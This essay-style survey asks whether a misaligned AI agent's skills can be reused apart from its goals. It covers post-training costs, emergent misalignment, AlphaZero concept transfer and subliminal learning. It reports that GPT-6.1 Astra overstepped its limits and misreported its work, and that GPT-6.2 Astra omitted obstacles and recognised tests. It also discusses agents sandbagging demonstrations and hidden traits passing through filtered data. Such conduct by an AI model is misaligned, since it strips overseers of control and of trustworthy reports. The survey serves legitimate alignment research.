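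An obvious reply is that the divisions merely reflect values stored elsewhere. Aronowitz agrees that this can be true of an artificial agent. A designer can choose the agent's representation $c$ by weighing the expected value of the best plan it allows, $U(\pi_c)$, against the cost of computing with it, $C(c)$:

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Suppose using a flat plan of a hedge maze takes 1 unit of effort and using a full 3D model takes 4. A robot that walks the maze can earn a reward of 9 with the flat plan and 9.5 with the 3D model. Subtracting the effort leaves 8 and 5.5, so the flat plan is better. A robot that trims the hedges can earn only 2 with the flat plan, because it leaves out their height, and 9 with the 3D model. Subtracting the effort leaves 1 and 5, so the 3D model is better. Each robot's representation follows from its reward, and someone who saw only the representations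 could guess which robot was which.

This changes when someone redirects the walker to trim hedges. The flat plan is now left over from the robot's earlier goal, like Masha's question about lunch. Redirecting a machine can therefore create the mismatch that Aronowitz finds in people. Value-equivalent models carry the same risk because they leave out whatever didn't affect the original reward.

Aronowitz gives another example of the damage this can do. Hamza cares about birds and, of the options he considers, always chooses the one that harms them least. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing and picks double, which is slightly safer for birds. A visible coating would protect them much better. Hamza knows this, but he never asks whether a window has a coating when he compares his options. An agent could likewise have the right new goal and the relevant knowledge, and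 still do badly because it asks the same questions it asked under its old goal.

Whether the old divisions count as values is partly a question of terminology. A salvager doesn't need to settle it, because she has to find and change the outdated divisions either way. The terminology does matter for Aronowitz's further claim that Masha could reasonably resolve her conflict either by dropping the old question or by caring about the answer again. If a redirected agent did the same, its goal might gradually shift back towards the old one because of how it still divides the world.

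### What each argument rules out

Most of these arguments, if correct, show that an agent's goal and its abilities are not in separate parts of the agent. Someone might still be able to put the agent to a new use.

| Argument | Redirecting | Lifting out | Clean division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas need a mind | Open | Blocked unless the new system can interpret the part | Blocked |
| Values consist of other abilities | Open, but no single part to replace | Open for shared skills | Blocked, at least in people |
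| Taylor's obliqueness | Open, but the new goal may drift | Open | Blocked |
| Competition favours intelligence | Open at first, less secure among rivals | Open | Blocked in the long run |
| The goal slot forms too late | Lasting change blocked | Hard while the mind is a mess | Blocked until the slot forms |
| Competence made of habits | Blocked where suitable habits are missing | Hard for a planner spread over many habits | Blocked for planning, open for knowledge |
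| Values in the agent's divisions | Incomplete until the divisions change | Open, but the part brings old divisions with it | Blocked in people |

Only Soares's argument and the argument from habits count directly against redirecting an agent, and both leave exceptions. Soares's argument is about goals that have to survive the agent's growth into a superintelligence, so it doesn't rule out temporarily redirecting a weaker agent. The argument from habits doesn't rule out new goals that use the same habits. The strongest obstacle to lifting abilities out of an agent is Benson-Tilsen's claim that ideas depend on a mind, but this obstacle is weaker if the receiving system already has similar concepts.

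## Language models that keep their abilities while their aims change

Language models provide stronger evidence than any other kind of AI that the same machinery can serve many goals. Most arguments about entanglement concern minds that nobody has built, but people already change what language models do every day. For example, a company can post-train copies of one base model into a customer-service assistant, a programming agent and a research agent. These copies have different aims, but they all rely on the grammar, facts and methods that the base model learned.

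### What post-training costs

Leading companies rarely publish how they divide their spending between the two stages, but a smaller project gives an idea of the scale. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters that could already use tools to some extent. The model first imitated 3,000 attempts that another model, Kimi K2.6, had made at office tasks. It then practised 363 tasks by reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each.

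Successful attempts are typically 80,000 to 100,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. At 90,000 tokens each, the imitation takes 270 million tokens and one round of practice takes 261 million. With ten rounds of practice, the total is 2.9 billion. If the model's original training used 20 trillion tokens, the further training adds about one part in 7,000. Practice costs more per token, because the model writes its attempts one token at a time and people have to design the tasks. But even if every token of further training cost a hundred times as much as a token of the original training, the further training would add only about 1.4% to the cost. Large companies probably spend a much higher share, since they run reinforcement learning for far longer.

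Such figures make $R$ look close to 1, but they can overstate the value of reusing an old agent. $R$ compares reuse with building from scratch, and someone with a misaligned agent may also have the base model it came from. Suppose the base model cost 100 units and post-training it for the new aim would cost another 5. If retraining the misaligned agent costs 2, $R$ is 1 − 2/105, or about 0.98, compared with starting from nothing, but only 1 − 2/5, or 0.6, compared with starting from the base model. If the agent's old habits make retraining harder and raise its cost to 8, $R$ is still about 0.92 compared with starting from nothing, but −0.6 compared with starting from the base model. In that case, the salvager would do better to discard the agent and post-train the base model.

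Post-training takes few resources, which shows that base models can be repurposed. Whether a finished agent is also worth reusing depends on how much useful ability post-training adds.

### What changes inside the model

Thinking models are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what these models learn in post-training by trying to rebuild the difference between a thinking model and a base model from simple parts. They used patterns in a thinking model's activations to sort the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a vector (a list of numbers) that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its activations.

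In the combined system, the base model writes the text. Wherever the thinking model would choose a different next token, the thinking model's activations determine which kind of reasoning is due, and the system adds the matching vector. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{combined} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

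If the base model solves 40% of problems and the thinking model solves 80%, closing 76% of the gap raises the score to about 70%, and closing 11% raises it to about 44%.

On maths problems, the system's results varied with how the thinking model had been trained. For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, it closed an average of 76% of the gap while changing only about 5–12% of the tokens. For four trained by distillation, it closed an average of 11%, ranging from nothing for the two smallest to 15–20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use methods that the base model already has, while distillation installs new methods. For QwQ-32B, which learned from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, the system closed about 20% of the gap. This fits their reading, though QwQ-32B is the only model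 of its kind in the study.

If the same is true of agents, their reasoning methods are not specific to their goals, because the methods existed before anyone rewarded the model for using them. But the salvager could then get these methods from the base model instead. The agent mainly adds the ability to choose when to use each method, and timing that suits maths problems may not suit other work. The combined system also can't replace the thinking model, because it has to run both models to determine when to add a vector.

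*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by studying models' answers. It reports that the reasoning a model produces after reinforcement learning already appears among its base model's answers if the base model is asked enough times, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as this training continues.

Training can raise a model's scores while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But over 200 attempts, the base model's chance of solving each problem at least once is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%, while the trained model never solves the second. Training has made the model's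 abilities more goal-specific, and someone who cares about the second problem would do better with the base model.

How much of an ability came from the base model depends on how often that model already gave good answers. If 2% of its answers were good, a user would have an even chance of seeing one within about 35 attempts. If only one in a million were good, the user would need about 700,000 attempts for the same chance, so training that raised the rate to 50% would in practice have created a new ability.

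The study covered six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the limit may not apply to later ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit for curriculum training, which presents tasks in a planned order. If reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its base, some agents will have abilities that a salvager can't get by going back to the base model.

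### Habits that carry over to other work

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model at tasks it wasn't trained on. Ritchie and colleagues trained a model on office tasks covering spreadsheets, calendars, web research and file management. The training included no software engineering, but the model also got better at repairing software.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
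| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4, calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, repairing software | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The office tasks contained no facts about the software in the test, so the improvement probably came from how the model organised its work. On the software tasks, it ran formal tests in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. Its solutions added about 112 lines of code on average, down from 416, and rereading made up a smaller share of its reading.

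Some of the failures that disappeared after training were also similar across the two kinds of work. In one office task, every course in a student's schedule had to be at second-year level. The original model noticed that one course broke this rule but chose it anyway while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote correct code and then changed it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model kept to the original requirement in both cases.

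This is good evidence that the habits are not tied to office work, but weaker evidence about what produced them. Ritchie and colleagues trained one model once, and did not compare office tasks with an equal amount of software training. Some of the gain may have come from imitating Kimi K2.6. The researchers also work at Surge AI, which supplies training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such data has wide benefits.

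The model also kept the same aim throughout in one important sense, because it was always trying to complete whatever task the user gave it. The user, like Benito's employer, assigned new tasks without changing the motive for doing them. A salvager whose agent pursues something other than its instructions has to change more than the task.

### Removing a bad tendency

Developers sometimes want to remove one bad tendency from a model while keeping its skills. In the Anthropic project *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to do this. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models. They tackled ten failings one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's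 refusals).

Five agents worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and used the scores to choose what to try next. For every safety test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1 a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

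Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. This pushed the agents towards changes that worked across the tests. When the agents had to improve on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

For all ten failings, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. Gains also appeared in models at least 1.8 times as large, and in almost all of the audits that used longer conversations. But the failings did not disappear. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

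The agents weren't allowed to train a model on answers from a stronger one. In 74% of their methods, they trained the model at least partly on its own answers. For sycophancy, nearly every method collected answers in which the model had not given in to the user, then trained it to answer that way more often. The small models could therefore already behave better, and training made them do so more reliably. This resembles what Venhoff and colleagues found about reasoning and helps explain why half an hour of training could make a difference.

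Finding such a method costs more than applying it. Running each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the cost of training and testing the models. A salvager would have to include the cost of the search in $C_{\text{reuse}}$ the first time, but could then apply the same method to later models for much less.

Chen and colleagues measured ability after each fix, using MMLU, which tests college-level knowledge, GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if, on any of these tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the interval for the original model's. This rule catches large losses better than small ones. On a test of 500 questions, for example, a model could fall from 60% to 52% and still pass, because each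 interval extends a little over 4 points either way and the two would overlap. None of the three tests measures an agent's skill at long tasks, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't measure.

They also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial training but lacked most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an audit of all ten failings. The released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The makers of the open model Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of answers marked to show which was better, 125 times as many examples, though they were trying to correct far more than ten failings.

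The evidence that ability survived is weaker for this model. Chen and colleagues rejected any data that worsened one of the ten failings, made the model more likely to suspect a test, or made it refuse harmless requests, but their main account of the run describes no test of knowledge, maths or agent skills. The model was also an early version that hadn't finished training, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could correct a finished agent with firmly established aims. They also didn't test whether any of their improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

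### OpenAI's second attempt at Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a less controlled example of the same problem. OpenAI shelved the model for overstepping its limits and misreporting its work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard.

That improvement may be connected to the faults, though this is still a guess. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a customer's record but forgets to give it access to the file. An agent that gives up easily stops and says it has no access, while a more persistent one may look for another way in. If so, training that strengthens persistence can weaken restraint, even though both seem desirable separately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Saachi Jain,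 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said "there's a trade-off" for anything to do with safety and alignment.

Results from the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that a model can be both persistent and restrained. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the mix of text in pre-training to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. A model's aims therefore depend partly on the base model that pre-training produces, not only on post-training, and part of the cost of good behaviour may fall in that expensive first stage.

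GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main results from OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

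If GPT-6.2 Astra uses the base model that OpenAI reportedly planned to keep, OpenAI repaired much of that model's behaviour in seven weeks while preserving its abilities. The repair looks incomplete, because GPT-6.2 Astra is still weak at honest reporting, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. The scores may also overstate the repair, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

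### Narrow training with broad effects

People can change a language model's aims without intending to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of caution, in which a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model with emergent misalignment may misbehave even when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

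*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, by training it on risky financial data. The paper then tried to reverse the effect by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it writes. The vector pointed in the direction that represented honesty in the original, well-behaved model.

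| Model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After training on risky financial data | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Same, with one method of steering | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Same, with another method of steering | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Both methods of steering made the model more honest than it had been originally, so the vector still worked after the harmful training. The model had kept its internal direction for honesty even though it behaved less honestly, which should help anyone who wants to redirect it. But steering removed only about 40–50% of the misaligned answers, so training on risky financial data must have changed more than honesty. Anyone redirecting the model this way would also need the original model or another source for the vector.

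Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One common explanation is that a base model has learned to imitate many characters, and narrow training can shift it from one to another. If the training examples all contain reckless investment advice, a model could fit them by learning a special rule about investments, or by moving towards a character who doesn't care what happens to the person asking. If the model already has a direction for such a character, moving towards it may take a smaller change than learning the rule, and would also affect the model's medical advice. Taylor argued that an agent needs to add little to specify a goal if it can reuse concepts it already has. If this explanation is right, narrow training reuses the model's concepts in that way.

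Several findings in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The changes in activations on training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test questions, as one would expect if the same internal change affected both. The model's activations on a question before the narrow training could also be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned. Zhang and colleagues then varied the learning schedule to look for a version of the model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case of one. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily produce one, though it doesn't prove that such a version is impossible.

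The effect takes different forms depending on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. It adds that researchers have supported competing explanations of the effect with different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet compare the explanations fairly.

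Emergent misalignment is good evidence that skills and aims can become linked during training. It does not show that they are inseparable in the trained model, and the steering results suggest that people can change some of the aims afterwards. But if someone gives an agent a new aim and then teaches it a new skill, the later training may alter the aim, and tests of the skill alone would not reveal this. They would have to check the agent's behaviour on unrelated tasks after every round of training.

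Broad effects can also make repairs harder. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failing can worsen another, so they tackled all ten together in Claude Opus 4.8. For example, training a model to give the same answer however a user phrases a question can reduce sycophancy, but it can also entrench a bad tendency the model already has.

### Many writers and one goal

Language models may be unusually easy to redirect because a base model learns to predict text written by people with very different aims. To predict a burglar's messages, a police report and a locksmith's manual, it needs knowledge of locks that serves all three, and it has to infer the kind of writer from the opening lines. XLand's agents also trained on many goals and received the current one as input. This generality would be expected from varied training, so it is little evidence of how easily an agent that has only ever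 pursued one goal could be redirected.

Many agents now start out as language models, so they have already had varied training. It is unclear how much of their generality survives long reinforcement learning on a narrow objective. An agent that spends months learning to trade shares profitably might keep its knowledge of medicine and law, since the training doesn't reward forgetting it. But training changes numbers in the model that many abilities depend on, so an ability that isn't rewarded could deteriorate as a side effect.

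"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?" found that models could often solve a narrower range of problems as training went on, while Ritchie and colleagues found gains well outside the training tasks. The difference may come from how varied the training tasks were. Ritchie and colleagues used office tasks from 27 categories, so a trick that worked with one spreadsheet program would have helped with only a few of them, whereas training on a single narrow objective doesn't penalise such tricks.

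To test this directly, researchers could save copies of a language model at several points during long reinforcement learning on one goal, then retrain each copy and the base model for a second goal and compare the processor time needed. Suppose the base model needs 1,000 hours to reach a certain score, an early copy needs 400 and a late copy needs 1,500. The copies' values of $R$ compared with the base model would be 0.6 and −0.5, meaning that the agent was worth salvaging at first but not later. The test would have to include several second goals, because an agent trained to trade shares might adapt quickly to trading currencies but slowly to giving medical advice. Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Ritchie and colleagues made this comparison, so their results don't show whether a late copy would be a better or worse starting point than the base model.

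## Ways of getting useful machinery out of an agent

Even when retraining an agent would cost more than starting again from its base model, the agent may have knowledge that people lack or a skill that no other system has. Its owner could study that knowledge, train another model on the agent's outputs, move one of its parts into another system, or redirect the agent, and each method requires something different from the machinery.

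### A microscope instead of an agent

Reading off is attractive because nobody has to let the agent act. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes a plan for building AI that people would use only in this way. Hubinger calls it microscope AI and attributes it to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Developers would train a network to predict data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those findings to make their own decisions.

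A microscope AI shows people what a network has learned, while an oracle AI answers their questions. Google Translate works like an oracle because people use its translations. A microscope version would show people what the program had learned about languages. Someone who distrusts a network's answers could still use it as a microscope, unless it had also learned to deceive the interpretability tools, a possibility Hubinger raises.

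Olah doubts that microscopes can compete with agents. According to Hubinger, he thinks they might be viable if interpretability tools became much better and the leading AI developers were far ahead of their rivals. The plan also starts with a network that has learned to predict data in general. Someone salvaging machinery from an agent starts with a network that may not have learned things its old goal didn't require, as with the lamp in the corridor.

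Olah expects networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improve, up to about human level. Beyond that, he expects the concepts to stay sharply defined but become unfamiliar to people. If so, the knowledge most worth extracting will also be the hardest to understand. Chess is a good place to test this, because programs have played it better than people for decades.

### Looking for ideas that chess players don't have

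AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, combines a neural network with a search that compares lines of play. It learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can recover many human chess concepts from its network.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero probably learned the concepts found in these positions late, since its two versions disagreed there.

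For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had also considered. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines. The researchers looked for a list of weights $v$, with as few large entries as possible, such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \qquad \text{at every step } t$$

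The list $v$ then represents something that AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of throughout. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids. In one position, AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, although most players would continue an attack on the black king with a rook. The $v$ for this position roughly represents manoeuvres of this kind across the whole board.

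This produced many candidate concepts, some of which applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate to an earlier saved copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained the copy to match the finished program's move probabilities on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. Copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

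The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and recorded which patterns of activations each set produced. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

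The filters also discard ideas that people already have, which someone salvaging AlphaZero's knowledge might want as much as the new ones, so the figure doesn't mean that 98% of that knowledge is impossible to share. But some discarded candidates may be real knowledge that the earlier copy couldn't learn from a few examples. The method also misses any concept that a single list of weights can't represent.

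### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

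| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives 44%, which fits 7 of 16.) The grandmasters' combined correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their other figures suggest it should be larger. The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error is at least about 0.32. That puts the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with about 7 using the published figure.

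It is harder to tell what caused the grandmasters' gain because they had no comparison group, while the earlier copies of AlphaZero had one that trained on random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players at this level, who already look for unusual moves.

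One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so White could later give up a queen, usually worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Grandmasters know each of these ideas separately, but the combination surprised this one. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

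The method doesn't produce a description of the concept, and the researchers' own attempts to describe it were vague, so they taught it by example. That worked because the pupils already understood chess extremely well and could work out what the examples had in common. Someone who had just learned the rules would have seen a series of odd moves. Benson-Tilsen's point that an idea needs a mind to use it applies here, but the pupils could use AlphaZero's concept with their own minds.

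The pupils also shared AlphaZero's goal of winning. A player who wanted to keep as many pawns as possible would have little use for a lesson on when to sacrifice a queen. A difference in goals matters even more when the agent's goal is bad, because the study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Someone who learns to copy a misaligned agent's choices may learn its priorities along with its skill. Anyone salvaging that skill would need to test the lessons against results they care about.

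### Teaching another model

The earlier copy of AlphaZero learned quickly by distillation. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, it matched the finished program on new positions for the same concept as often as a version with 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training. The comparison covers only positions chosen to illustrate that concept, so the copy hadn't caught up at chess in general.

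Agent-specific machinery doesn't prevent distillation, because the student develops its own machinery and only has to reproduce the teacher's outputs. For example, the model that learned office work partly from Kimi K2.6's attempts didn't need any of Kimi's internal representations. Goal-specific machinery is a bigger problem. A student can learn only from what the teacher does, so an owner who wants a skill for a new goal has to get the old agent to demonstrate it. A misaligned agent might refuse or do it badly on purpose.

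The student should also acquire the skill without the goal. The obvious precaution is to remove everything that expresses the goal from the teacher's outputs before training. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can fail, and called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how the experiment works:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats.
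2. It continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. A copy of the original model, which never sees the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.
4. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy now sometimes answers "cat" more often than it did before.

A student model trained to match a teacher's outputs can also pick up unrelated traits, because a model's parameters each affect many outputs. Suppose one parameter influences both how often a model writes the digit 7 and how often it names cats. A student that adjusts this parameter to write 7 as often as the teacher does will also name cats more often. In another model, the parameter that affects sevens may have no effect on how often it names cats.

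Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which a short calculation can illustrate. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by $\Delta$:

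$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. But the argument holds only for small changes, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer. It also gives no reason to expect transfer to a student with different starting parameters, because the same change could have a quite different effect on that student.

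### How much passes without anyone noticing

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Owls*). If this held generally, someone salvaging an agent's abilities could guard against passing on its goals by choosing a student model with a different base.

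Later work mostly supports that precaution. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group, and measured the gain among those students.

| What differed between teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among them |
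|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting parameters and order of the data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer is therefore possible without a shared base model, but far weaker. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models. In its tests with cats, dogs and tigers, the biggest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%.

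All these results used sequences of numbers. Tang and colleagues point out that other researchers have passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering it. Text can carry more meaning than numbers, and most of what a salvager would want to copy from an agent is text, such as its plans and explanations.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is even with a shared base. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the model's instructions. One model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. Training on the teacher's numbers raised this to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instruction as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test used none. They also found that the effect disappeared when training could change all the model's parameters, but Tang and colleagues found transfer under those conditions in a small Pythia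 model. A salvager can't assume the effect is absent, and a quick test could easily miss it.

A model can also pass on a skill through text that seems unrelated to it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have learned in earlier training. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary requests, with all digits and related words removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student was trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen words learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average.

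Letter counting transferred from teacher to student more easily, perhaps because the original model could already do it to some extent. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%, even though it trained only on the words the teacher chose in answers about other topics.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a conditional habit, which is a better model of a hidden goal than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered 23.5% of requests with women's names in French, and none of those with men's names. Someone who tested the student only with men's names would have concluded that it hadn't picked up the habit.

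In other cases, the student may instead acquire a trait similar to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer within clusters of similar colours. Tests for an unwanted goal would therefore need to cover related goals too.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues showing that the transfer of traits depends mostly on a few tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removes the effect, but finding them requires a second teacher without the unwanted trait. The paper also uses changes in the student's parameters to identify acquired traits, without access to the training data. This combines two of the methods, copying a skill by distillation and then examining the student's parameters to find what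 else it has learned.

### Moving a part

Lifting out requires the new system to understand the part's outputs and supply inputs that the part can use. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is an easy case, because engineers design it as a separate component. They leave a model's original parameters $W_0$ unchanged and train two much smaller grids of numbers, $B$ and $A$, to add to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

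The rank $r$ sets the adapter's size, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it acts. If $W_0$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Anyone can detach the adapter and attach it to another copy of the model, but it's useless without $W_0$ because it contains only corrections to $W_0$.

Adapters can also help researchers trace where a trait comes from. Nief and colleagues switched on their adapter only at the model's own name in its system prompt, and recovered most of the learned preference for cats and for eagles. When they copied activations from the model with the adapter into the original model, which had a different system prompt, the preference appeared there too, without further training. But the two models shared a base, and a favourite animal is much simpler than a skill.

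Skills may be harder to pack into a small part. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single vector to make the original model predict the random network when the vector was added to the model's activations. On inputs like those in training, it did as well as the distilled student, explaining 39% of the variation. On unfamiliar inputs, it explained only 11%, while the student still explained 29%. With the best vector for counting letters, the model never answered correctly when the count was outside the range used in training. A part like this could do well in tests on familiar problems and then fail on unfamiliar ones.

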